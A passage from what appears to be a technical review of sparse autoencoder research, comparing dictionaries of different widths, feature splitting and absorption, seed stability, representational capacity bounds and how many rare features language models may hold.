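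The researchers trained 468 TopK autoencoders on about a billion examples each. The smallest had 128 latents and the largest had one for every atom. An atom counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. In a separate test, a latent had to be active on nearly the same inputs as the atom. The researchers then ranked the atoms from most to least common and recorded how far down the ranking they could go with at least 90 per cent recovered.

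They did much better than the theorem guarantees, perhaps partly because the theorem covers any dictionary with a low enough loss, including ones that training wouldn't produce.

They also checked whether latents persisted, meaning that they had a match in every wider autoencoder. Two latents matched if the correlation between their strengths was at least 0.8. With s = 1.6 and the correct limit of k = 8, between 93.6 and 96.1 per cent of latents persisted on the unrelated atoms, depending on the width. Tiles would mostly fail this test, because if a wider autoencoder divides a tile in half, the correlation between the old tile and either half is only about 0.7, and it falls to 0.5 for a quarter.

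When the researchers compared activity, between 91.9 and 99.1 per cent of latents in the families persisted. When they compared directions, only 61.5 per cent persisted at a width of 128, rising to 91.8 per cent at 2,048. Many latents in the small autoencoders were therefore active on the same inputs as latents in larger ones but pointed in different directions. Latents that mix a parent with its children would produce this pattern, so their directions can change with width even when every feature is discrete.

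The wrong sparsity level can also make latents look unstable. When k was far below eight, the latents' activity persisted much less, even where their directions still matched.

Other planted features have been much harder to find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 100-dimensional activations containing 3,200 features with random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. The autoencoders had the correct number of latents and the correct average sparsity. Three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK autoencoder recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data.

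These activations were much more crowded. In compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, the number of dimensions needed to recover M features, with K active at once, is roughly proportional to K·ln(M/K). This expression gives 50 for the simulations by Peng and colleagues, which had 512 dimensions, and about 100 for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which had only 100. For a model with 3,072 dimensions and 131,072 atoms, 128 of them active at a time, it gives about 890, which would be between these two cases relative to the number of dimensions. Crowding may not be the only obstacle to recovery, since Plascencia's runs on nested features also failed to recover the full set.

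The planted-atom simulations show that TopK autoencoders can find atoms under favourable conditions, where k is set correctly, each input contains a fixed number of atoms and the atoms' strengths are independent. They provide no evidence about whether language model activations are sums of atoms, because the simulations built every activation that way.

### Telling manifolds from discrete features

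Latents can become narrower or change direction with width on both kinds of data. The table lists what a researcher would expect to see in simple cases:

| | Tiled manifold | Captured manifold | Discrete features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in use as width grows | Keep increasing | Stop at about two per dimension | Stop at the number of features, unless combinations get latents too |
| Error as width grows | Falls slowly, especially in high dimensions | Close to zero once the subspace has its latents | Falls as rarer features get latents |
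| Latents active together | Neighbours at most | Most pairs | Depends on which features occur together |

If the number of latents levels off, open-ended tiling is unlikely, but manifolds are still possible. Michaud and colleagues saw an early plateau on manifolds whose intensity varied, which would look much like the plateau on the parity tasks. Continued growth is also inconclusive, because a weak penalty kept F growing even on tasks with only twelve digits.

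When everything else is fixed, reconstruction error clearly separates flat manifolds from curved ones, but it is much less useful for separating curved manifolds from discrete features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, every feature was discrete and the autoencoder had a latent for each one, yet three of the designs left about 30 per cent of the variance unexplained. A large error can therefore come from crowded features or poor training, without any curvature.

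Co-activation is useful for finding latents that belong together, but it is poor evidence of whether they tile a continuous manifold or represent discrete features. Latents for dog breeds exclude one another, just as latents that each cover part of a circle do. The final step of the Ising method, principal component analysis, helps distinguish the two cases only if neighbouring tiles overlap. If exactly one tile is active at a time, the variation spreads evenly over many components, as it would for breeds.

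Comparing the latents' directions as well would help tell a manifold from discrete features. The directions of 32 tiles on a circle all lie in one plane, while 32 breeds with unrelated directions span 32 dimensions. However, two discrete features with varying strengths could be mistaken for a manifold, because latents for their different mixtures also lie in a plane. A curve that bends through many dimensions could also be mistaken for discrete features, since its tiles could span almost as many dimensions as separate features would.

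None of these experiments planted both manifolds and families of discrete features in the same activations and then widened the autoencoder. Such an experiment would show which of the two the additional latents represent, and how often the Ising method mistakes a family of discrete features for a manifold.

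## Comparing dictionaries of different widths

Researchers have often trained wider autoencoders on real networks. They have no list of true features to check the results against, but they can compare dictionaries of different widths. If a small dictionary's latents each cover a broad region of a continuous manifold, a larger dictionary should split them into narrower ones. If they are common discrete features, the larger dictionary should keep them. The result can depend on the rule for deciding when two latents count as the same.

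### Rules for matching latents

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, describe three measures of similarity, each of which equals 1 for a perfect match:

- Direction similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two latents' directions.
- Activation similarity compares strengths across inputs. It is the average product of the two strengths, divided by the square root of the product of their average squares.
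- Causal similarity compares how the network's output changes when one removes each latent's contribution.

Direction similarity and activation similarity can give opposite results, even in a dictionary that reconstructs its data exactly. Suppose one latent is active when a feature's strength is at most 2, and a second latent with the same direction is active when it is above 2. Their direction similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Two perpendicular latents that are always active together at equal strength have a direction similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1. Causal similarity can differ from both. If later layers ignore the component that two nearly parallel directions share, the two latents can change the output in opposite ways.

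Splitting can lower activation similarity without changing direction similarity. Suppose a wider dictionary splits a latent into children that keep its direction but divide its inputs between them. Each child has a direction similarity of 1 with the parent. Its activation similarity is the square root of its share of the parent's average squared activation. At the common match threshold of 0.7, a direction test would count the parent as persisting after every such split. An activation test would only just do so when two children divide the squared activation equally, since each would score 0.71.

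Researchers also have to decide how many partners a latent may have. The simplest rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so many latents can share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm matches latents one-to-one in the way that maximises their average similarity. A parent with four children then matches only one of them, and the other three are left with unrelated partners or none.

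Suvorikova and colleagues propose a third rule, based on optimal transport. Each latent has a mass equal to its share of its dictionary's energy. A transport plan distributes this mass over the latents of the other dictionary, with a larger penalty for moving mass between less similar latents. The plan with the lowest total penalty can split a parent's mass among all its children. In an idealised case of absorption, the share of the general latent's mass that moves to the specific latent equals the share of energy that the general latent lost.

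They illustrate this with two dictionaries trained on the same small story-writing model, TinyStories-1M. Each has a latent that responds most to "mom", "dad" and "my". In stories about families, 98.75 per cent of the first latent's mass goes to the second, but that mass makes up only 54.76 per cent of the second latent's total. The first latent is therefore almost contained in the second, and a yes-or-no match would not show this.

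The choice of rule also changed a conclusion about whole dictionaries. Suvorikova and colleagues tested whether five dictionaries for this model disagree more on stories about families than on stories about animals. The difference was 15 times its standard error under the energy-weighted plan, 6.9 times with nearest neighbours, 1.5 times when every latent had equal weight and 1.1 times with the Hungarian algorithm. The rules measure different quantities, so the largest ratio doesn't necessarily come from the best rule. A rule based only on directions can't find a difference between topics, because the directions don't change with the text.

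Weighting matters because weak latents cause much of the disagreement. In dictionaries with 3,072 or 6,144 latents, the weakest latents, which together hold a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the total cost. The strongest, which hold half of the energy, accounted for 16 to 29 per cent. The studies below mostly report the percentage of latents that match, which counts weak and strong latents equally. Two dictionaries can therefore have a low percentage of matching latents and still agree on most of what they reconstruct.

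### Moving latents into a smaller dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied what larger dictionaries add. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small, and also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Their method, stitching, adds the contribution of a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller dictionary's reconstruction. If the error falls, the latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction contains it twice.

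Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by their cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary. They classed a latent as novel if this similarity was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma Scope, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. In GPT-2, novel latents tended to lower the error. Shi and colleagues report that adding all the novel latents lowered the mean squared error by about 10 per cent.

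This is evidence against the simplest manifold reading, in which every new latent subdivides an old one. If four latents are evenly spaced on a circle, every direction on it is within 45 degrees of one of them. That is a cosine of at least 0.71, so a fifth latent on the circle would never count as novel. Higher-dimensional manifolds can take many more latents to cover. On the surface of a sphere in eight dimensions, it takes at least 56 latents to give every direction a cosine of at least 0.7 with its nearest latent. Some novel latents could therefore lie on a manifold that the smaller dictionary had barely covered.

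Reconstruction latents have to replace existing latents, so Leask and colleagues linked any two latents whose cosine similarity was above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. On average, the swaps lowered both the error and the number of active latents. By adding novel latents and swapping groups, they moved step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288.

In some groups, one old latent had split into several narrower ones. In others, one new latent resembled several old ones, which suggests that it combined them. Leask and colleagues give the example of a latent for "blue square" that replaces separate latents for "blue" and "square".

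To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. For example, it described a latent for Einstein as a sum of "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and other parts. The meta-SAE's latents resembled those of smaller dictionaries, and Leask and colleagues concluded that the latents of large dictionaries are often not atomic.

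This autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. "Scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" would fit Max Planck just as well, so what distinguishes Einstein must be in the remaining parts or in the unexplained 45 per cent. Shi and colleagues add that the test used only the directions and didn't examine when latents were active or the effects of changing them.

Peng and colleagues wrote small dictionaries' latents as sums of a large one's, which is the same kind of calculation in the other direction. Both calculations can succeed on the same data. If one dictionary has "pet" and "cat" and another has "pet" and "pet plus cat", each can express the other's latents by adding and subtracting. We therefore can't tell which latents are basic from sums of directions alone, and also have to check when the latents are active.

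### A latent that keeps its direction and loses its inputs

Chanin and colleagues made that check for a simple property, the first letter of a word, in the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations. They also predicted the letter from only the k most useful latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary. If the prediction improved sharply when they allowed one more latent, they counted the letter as split. The score for L jumped when they went from one latent to two, while the score for N hardly changed. Letters split more often in sparser dictionaries.

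To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words on which these latents were inactive and another latent was active in their place. The main latent for S was a good detector, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed words and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.) But it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. Removing the "short" latent's contribution lowered the output for the correct letter by more than 6 units relative to the average wrong letter. No other latent had an effect above 0.5.

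The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S. Removing this small component from the latent eliminated the whole effect. The model was therefore still using the information that "short" starts with S, but that information had moved into a latent that nobody would have labelled with a letter. A matching rule based on directions would not detect this change, because the S latent can keep its direction while it stops firing on some inputs.

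Average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and increased with both width and sparsity. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing these two settings isn't enough to solve the problem. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurement depends on three thresholds set by hand, counts only cases where a single latent takes over, and has no estimate of false positives. It also stops working from layer 18 onwards, where the model has moved the letter information to a different token.

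Splitting can go further. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 small, at least ten latents shared an attribute with only two values, so there was no single latent whose survival one could track.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Two dictionaries of different widths usually also start from different random weights, so attributing a difference between them to width requires knowing how much the starting weights matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order and varied only the random seed for the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder direction and its decoder direction both matched it to the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

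Two dictionaries with 32,768 latents for the small language model Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two with 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Matching latents by nearest neighbour gave essentially the same result as the Hungarian algorithm. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

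Many of the unshared latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation predicted its activity well. The latent matched to it in the other dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

Agreement fell when the dictionaries were wider or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, because sparser dictionaries and longer training increase absorption but improved agreement. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Leask and colleagues had found that 94 per cent of latents in a GPT-2 dictionary had a near match under another seed, but that dictionary had only 3,072 latents.

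Shared starting weights can also inflate the agreement between dictionaries. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed, which may partly explain the matches between dictionaries for different layers. Similarly, Shi and colleagues describe a type of autoencoder, known for its stability, that had always started from the same point and lost its advantage once the starting points were independent.

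If the features form manifolds, SAEs trained from different seeds should disagree somewhat, because latents that cover a plane evenly could settle at any rotation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found evidence consistent with this by estimating how likely each latent was to reappear in an independent run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they lay in low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared across runs.

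Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data that contained features with several dimensions. The autoencoders found the correct subspace each time but divided it into different latents. A subspace that reappears doesn't have to contain a curve, since a flat plane without preferred axes would give the same result. The unstable latents also don't have to come from a few large manifolds, since their triggers are rare and superficial. The finding does mean that two autoencoders can represent much of the same space even when few of their individual latents match.

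### Latents that survive in larger dictionaries

Peng and colleagues report more stability than these results suggest. They studied two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector so that it can be compared with other texts. They trained TopK dictionaries on about 90 million embeddings per model, at nine widths from 512 to 131,072. They increased k, the number of active latents, from 32 to 128 as the width grew.

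The atomic theory predicts that latents for common atoms will reappear in every wider dictionary. Peng and colleagues called a latent persistent if it had a one-to-one match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each larger dictionary. At a width of 4,096, 72.6 per cent of latents persisted for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron when compared by direction, and 59.7 and 66.4 per cent when compared by activity.

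They also repeated some of the Gemini runs with another seed, or with k fixed at 128:

| Width | Directions that a second seed also finds | Directions that persist | Directions that persist if the small dictionary has k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

At a width of 512, a second run reproduces nearly all the directions, but only 59 per cent persist in the larger dictionaries, so greater width does change many of them. The test is also hardest for the smallest dictionary, because its latents need a match in eight larger ones. At 32,768, the reproduction and persistence rates are close, so the random starting weights could account for most of the failures to persist.

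More frequent latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. Larger dictionaries also kept about as many common latents as smaller ones while adding a longer tail of rare ones. Peng and colleagues contrast this with k-means, which divides the whole space into a chosen number of clusters. All its clusters became smaller as their number grew. This difference comes partly from the methods themselves, because k-means puts each text in exactly one cluster, while a text can activate up to 128 latents. Still, if every latent kept splitting, the common latents should have disappeared.

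The second test compared dictionaries trained on different data. Peng and colleagues split twelve of their datasets into halves, once at random and once by whether the datasets used Wikipedia, and trained a dictionary with 16,384 latents on each half. From 26 to 59 per cent of the directions matched between these dictionaries and one trained on all the data. At most 15 per cent of principal components matched, and usually about 1 per cent did.

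Only two of the ten pairs of training sets had no dataset in common, so some of the agreement may come from shared texts. Principal components are also a weak baseline. They must be at right angles to one another, so a change in one affects the rest, and any shift in the balance of topics can rotate them. The comparison shows that sparse dictionaries are less sensitive to the training data than principal components are, but this could also be true of features that tile a shared manifold.

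For the third test, Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with known categories: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the single latent that identified it best on half of the examples and measured its F1 score on the other half. Average scores were highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 at every level of all three hierarchies, for broad categories as well as narrow ones. For continents, however, they had to embed the question "what continent is [city] in" because no dictionary could reliably identify the continent from the city's name alone.

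### The letter "a"

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that a parent latent can disappear at an intermediate width and return later. Peng and colleagues found an example in the Gemini dictionaries. The table gives the recall of the best latent for words starting with "a", which is the share of such words on which it is active:

| Width | "ah-" | "ab-" | "ap-" | "as-" | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
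| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% | 96% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% | 37% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 96% |

With 512 latents, one latent covers the whole family. With 2,048, "ab", "ap" and "as" have separate latents, which are active on 78 to 89 per cent of their words, and the "a" latent is inactive on most of those words. The "a" latent is still active on every "ah" word, and "ah" has no comparable latent. With 131,072 latents, all four groups have their own latents, but the "a" latent is again active on nearly the whole family.

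The "a" latent hardly changed direction as the dictionary widened. When Peng and colleagues wrote it as a sum of latents from the largest dictionary, the coefficient of that dictionary's "a" latent was 0.91 at a width of 512 and 0.92 at 2,048. Judged by direction, the latent would seem to persist throughout, even though it missed almost two thirds of these words in the middle of the range.

The directions of the narrower latents did change. At a width of 2,048, the "ab" latent still contained some of the direction of its parent, "a". In the largest dictionary, the latents for different prefixes were almost at right angles, with a median cosine of 0.008, compared with 0.144 at a width of 32,768. This fits the account in which intermediate latents are mixtures that separate in wider dictionaries.

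But k, the number of latents that can be active at once, had changed along with the width. It was 32 for the dictionaries with 512 and 2,048 latents and 128 for the largest. When Peng and colleagues raised k to 128 for the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that limiting active latents too strictly, rather than having too few latents, may be the main cause of feature splitting. This control tested widths of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 but not 2,048, so it could have missed a narrow dip.

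The result supports the theory's claim that parents and children can coexist in a TopK dictionary. In the largest Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one latent was usually active whenever a more specific one was, such as "potatoes" and "hash browns". But the result weakens the claim that extra width restores lost parents, because looser sparsity alone explains the return of the "a" latent. The letter example also has little bearing on manifolds, since there is nothing between "ab" and "ap" for a model to represent.

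### Why the results differ

The studies' results are closer at equal widths than their headline figures are. At a width of 32,768, two runs on Gemini embeddings shared 54.5 per cent of directions, and two runs on Pythia shared 42 per cent under a stricter rule. Both groups of researchers find that agreement between runs is high in small dictionaries and falls as width increases. Peng and colleagues' headline figure of about 70 per cent is for dictionaries with 4,096 latents, while Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent is for dictionaries with 131,072.

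Some of the remaining gap may come from the difference between embedding models and language models. An embedding summarises a whole text and has to support comparisons of meaning. A language-model layer also holds information about spelling, punctuation and the next token. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents typically represented rare surface patterns of this sort. Peng and colleagues suggest running their tests on ordinary language-model layers next.

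The effect of the sparsity setting is less clear. Raising k to 128 brought back the "a" latent, but it lowered the persistence of directions in five of the six dictionaries where Peng and colleagues tried it. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that two seeds agreed less at higher k. This fits poorly with the atomic theory, under which the right k is the number of atoms in an input, whatever the width. However, a dictionary with 512 latents and k = 128 uses a quarter of its latents on every text, so it may be too small to be sparse. Peng and colleagues take the drop in persistence as support for the usual practice of raising k along with the width. If they are right, comparing widths at a fixed k puts the small dictionaries at a disadvantage, but changing k with the width confounds the effects of the two.

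The dictionaries also differ in how they enforce sparsity. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption increased with width in Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU autoencoders. Their training penalizes every active latent, while TopK training does not. Both findings may therefore be correct, with parents returning in TopK dictionaries and remaining absorbed in JumpReLU ones.

### What persistence says about manifolds

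Matching directions is a poor test for tiling. If a dictionary has four latents evenly spaced around a circle, every direction in that plane matches at least one of them at the 0.7 threshold. If a small dictionary tiles the circle with 12 latents and a larger one tiles it with 24, each old latent is at most 7.5 degrees from a new one, a cosine of at least 0.99. All 12 would count as persistent, although each new latent covers only half as much of the circle. The 70 per cent figure for directions could therefore include many such latents.

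Activity is more informative. If tiles split in proportion to dictionary width, a tile at width 4,096 would have about 32 successors at width 131,072. Its activation similarity with each would be around 0.18, well below the threshold. The 60 to 66 per cent of latents at width 4,096 that persisted by activity were therefore not splitting at that rate. A few may have split once and still passed the threshold because one successor kept at least half of the energy.

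The persistence of these latents, measured by their activity, is evidence against endless tiling, but it doesn't establish that they represent separate features. They could still belong to manifolds, either through subspace capture or because the tiling stopped early and the tiles stayed in place.

The 15,881 persistent directions from the Gemini dictionary with 32,768 latents correspond to only 12 per cent of the latents at 131,072. The dispute over endless splitting is mostly about the other latents, which appear only when a dictionary becomes very wide. A stitching test would help show what they represent. If most of them improve a smaller dictionary's reconstruction and point in different directions from its existing latents, they are more likely to be rare features. If most of them cluster in subspaces that the smaller dictionary already covers, they are better explained as tiles or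 combinations.

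## How many distinct features a model could hold and how many have been found

If most of the latents that appear only in very wide dictionaries are separate features, the network needs room for enormously many features. A layer has that room geometrically, but it is less clear how many features a network can learn and use, and whether the latents found so far should count as separate features.

### Room for a billion directions

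A space with d dimensions has room for at most d directions that are all at right angles to one another. Far more directions fit if they may overlap slightly. Suppose we pick M directions at random by setting each coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d. The cosine between any two of them is then an average of d coin flips, which is usually close to zero. The chance that any pair has a cosine outside ±μ is at most

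M²·exp(−dμ²/2)

One of the embedding models that Peng and colleagues studied has 4,096 dimensions. With μ = 0.15, every pair of directions must be within 9 degrees of a right angle. A billion random directions would meet this requirement with about 99 per cent probability. With 8,192 dimensions, about 10^19 random directions would meet it with the same probability.

The network also has to read the features back. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the weighted sum of directions a_i from a second part of the linear representation hypothesis, linear accessibility. This means that a later layer can estimate the strength of feature i by multiplying x by a fixed reading direction b_i:

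b_i·x = z_i(b_i·a_i) + (the sum of z_j(b_i·a_j) over the other active features)

The first term should be close to z_i, and the rest is interference. If K features are active, with strengths of at most 1 and overlaps below μ, the interference is less than Kμ. Keeping it below ε requires overlaps below ε/K, and random directions achieve this when d is proportional to K²·ln M.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no cleverer choice of directions helps much. If d is too small, some reading direction must overlap by more than ε/K with at least 2K other features. At least K of these overlaps have the same sign, so when those K features are active together, the reading is off by more than ε. Compressed sensing needs fewer dimensions because its decoder can search for a sparse combination that reproduces the activation. The table compares the formulas for a billion features:

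| Active features (K) | Enough for a sparse search: K·ln(M/K) | Required for linear reading: (K²/ln K)·ln(M/K) | Enough for linear reading: K²·ln M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 800 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 35,000 | 210,000 |

The formulas omit constant factors, so the table shows how the requirements grow, not how many dimensions a real model needs. Adding a bias and an activation function to the reading doesn't remove the nearly quadratic growth in K.

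These bounds cover the worst combination of active features. For the billion directions in 4,096 dimensions, they guarantee an error below 0.5 only if at most three features are active. Typical inputs are much easier, because most overlaps are around 1/64 and partly cancel. With 100 features active at strength 1, the interference on a typical reading is about 0.16, but about 700,000 of the billion absent features would still have readings above 0.5. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 reduces these false positives to about 150, but misses about ten of the hundred active features. A network that tolerates some errors could therefore use a very large number of features.

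Learning a billion feature directions may be harder than fitting them into the model's space. A billion unrelated directions with 4,096 coordinates each amount to 4 trillion numbers, while this embedding model has about 8 billion parameters. Even at one bit per coordinate, the list would take about 500 gigabytes. The model could build many directions from a smaller set of parts, but under the atomic theory those parts would be the atoms and the directions would be mixtures of them. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, cites theory and experiments in which the number of things a model can learn grows with the square of its number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, the square is about 17 million. Shi and colleagues say that, for some families of tasks, a network needs more width to compute a set of features than to store them.

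A model therefore has room for a vast set of discrete features, but it also has room for many curves, and we can't tell which it contains from the capacity bounds or from the similarity of directions alone. Garg and colleagues construct features that a linear readout can separate even though their directions are nearly parallel. They do this by adding the same vector to each of a set of nearly perpendicular directions. If that vector is three times as long as the originals, every pair has a cosine of about 0.9. A cluster of similar directions could therefore contain separate features, although this construction needs more dimensions for the same accuracy.

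### Which concepts get their own latent

In May 2024, Anthropic published a study of three dictionaries for a middle layer of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, though only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's latents were in use. Some of the added latents were splits of latents in a smaller dictionary. For example, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Other added latents, such as a group for earthquakes, had no nearby counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

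To find out which concepts had a latent of their own, the researchers gave the model phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent from the texts that activated it, and a person judged whether the description was specific to the concept. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary.

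The researchers then compared how often a concept appears with whether it has its own latent, using 100 to 200 names each for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common names nearly always had a latent, while rare ones usually didn't. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When they rescaled frequency by the number of latents in use, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

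By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion latents in use to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If two thirds of the latents again went unused, the dictionary would need close to 3 billion. The researchers also expected the required training data to grow in proportion to the number of latents, assuming that a dictionary needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept.

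A dictionary may represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. In the researchers' example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The 60 per cent figure is therefore the share of boroughs with a dedicated latent, and the dictionary may represent some of the others as combinations.

The frequency rule is also limited as evidence for discrete features, because the threshold alone can't distinguish new features from finer pieces of old ones. A method that simply cut the activations into N regions of roughly equal frequency would have nearly the same threshold, since a concept would fill its own region once it occurred in about one input in N. Dictionaries don't divide everything this evenly, though. Peng and colleagues found that wide ones keep many broad latents.

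The choice of concepts also favors the discrete reading, because elements and cities are already separate things. The researchers used names that one unambiguous word could express, which made the frequencies easier to measure. The study shows that larger dictionaries find rarer named things, but not what share of the 12 million latents represent named things.

### Finding rare concepts without a billion latents

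The frequency study left open whether a concept has to be common in the language model's training data or only in the dictionary's, because the two sets of text were very similar. In an experiment described in Anthropic's September 2024 research notes, the dictionary with 34 million latents had few that were specific to one rare, safety-related topic. Adding synthetic text on that topic to the dictionary's training data produced more specific latents. The language model hadn't changed, so frequency in the dictionary's data matters.

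Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, turned the same idea into a method. They used 9,200 tokens of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a large collection of web pages. They then took an existing dictionary for the language model Gemma-2b and trained it further on the retrieved text, keeping its width at 16,384. To measure coverage, they listed the ten output tokens that each latent promoted most. These lists contained many more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the lists from a dictionary further trained on the whole collection.

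A list of promoted tokens is only a rough substitute for a list of concepts. Still, both experiments show that researchers can find rare concepts in a chosen field without a dictionary wide enough to cover every concept. But they have to know which field to look in, which makes it harder to discover dangerous features that nobody expected.

Neither experiment distinguishes the two readings. In the allocation model, a manifold that becomes more common in the data also receives more latents. Extra text on a topic could therefore lead the dictionary to learn features it had missed or to divide a continuous region more finely.

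Later studies of other kinds of model also found that frequency matters. In Peng and colleagues' dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 per cent of the time. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that, on a collection of bird photographs, the dictionary learned no dedicated latent for purple underparts, which very few of the birds have. The paper also notes that larger dictionaries offer more candidates for each concept and so produce more accidental matches. This could explain some of the apparent gain in coverage with width, although Anthropic limited the problem by checking only five latents per concept.

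### Features too rare to find

In Anthropic's research notes of July 2024, Chris Olah argued that the dictionaries for Claude contained only a small fraction of its features. The largest had about 13 million features by his count, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. This suggested that Claude has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or more than a billion, and that the missing ones are correspondingly rarer in the data.

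Olah gave two other examples. Claude had information about him, but the dictionary was far from having a "Chris Olah" latent. A network might also have features for passages it has memorised, and there could be very many of these, each very rare. He suggested that rare features like these might make up the vast majority of a network's features and still be "effectively impossible for us to resolve". He called them dark matter by analogy with astronomy, where researchers study some things only through their influence on what they can see.

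Olah qualified the argument by noting that rare features matter less individually because they are seldom active. He also thought it uncertain but not impossible that a much more efficient kind of dictionary could find them. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that a model has a separate feature for each thing it can answer questions about. It needn't have one for a street intersection, for example, because the features for the two streets would identify it. A city with 2,000 streets has almost 2 million pairs of streets, but 2,000 features could describe every intersection. The model could also represent locations as points on an internal map with two continuous dimensions, which would fit the manifold reading.

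Coffee shops are a better example because neither the location nor the general idea of a café determines a shop's name or reputation, so the model must store something specific to each shop it knows. But it could store this in its weights and retrieve it when the name comes up, without giving the shop its own direction in the layer that the dictionary describes. The argument makes a long list of rare features plausible, but the estimate of a hundredfold increase rests on a guess about how the model stores what it knows.

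### Counts of families and shared latents

A more recent count is the 114,762 parent–child pairs that Peng and colleagues found in their largest Gemini dictionary. They ran this dictionary, which has 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts and treated a latent as active when its strength exceeded 0.05. A pair of latents counted if it met these conditions:

- The child was active on at least 100 texts, and the two were active together on at least 100.
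- The parent was active on more texts than the child, and on at least 70 per cent of the child's texts, after an allowance for sampling error.
- The child was active on at most half of the parent's texts.
- The parent was at least five times as common among the child's texts as in the whole collection.

This gave 154,316 pairs. Peng and colleagues then removed shortcuts. For example, they dropped a link from "Food" to "Cheddar" if "Cheese" connected the two. A latent can have several parents, so the final figure counts links rather than features. Latents average slightly less than one link each.

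One chain goes from "Music" to "Jazz" to "John Coltrane", so the broad latent exists alongside the narrow ones. But the test uses only when latents are active, so other arrangements can also pass it. Two latents with the same direction would pass if one responded at any strength and the other only at high strength. A broad tile that overlaps several narrow ones would also look like a parent with children. The labels are interpretations, and Peng and colleagues chose the 66 latents in their illustrations by hand.

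Peng and colleagues also compared the Gemini dictionary with an equally wide one for Nemotron. Directions can't be compared between the two models because they have different numbers of dimensions, so they measured how closely the latents' activation strengths were correlated over 89 million texts. About 11,000 pairs (8 per cent of each dictionary) had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21 per cent) had one of at least 0.5. The matches included latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and milkvetch, a genus of plants. As the dictionaries got wider, the number of matches rose, but the share of latents that matched generally fell.

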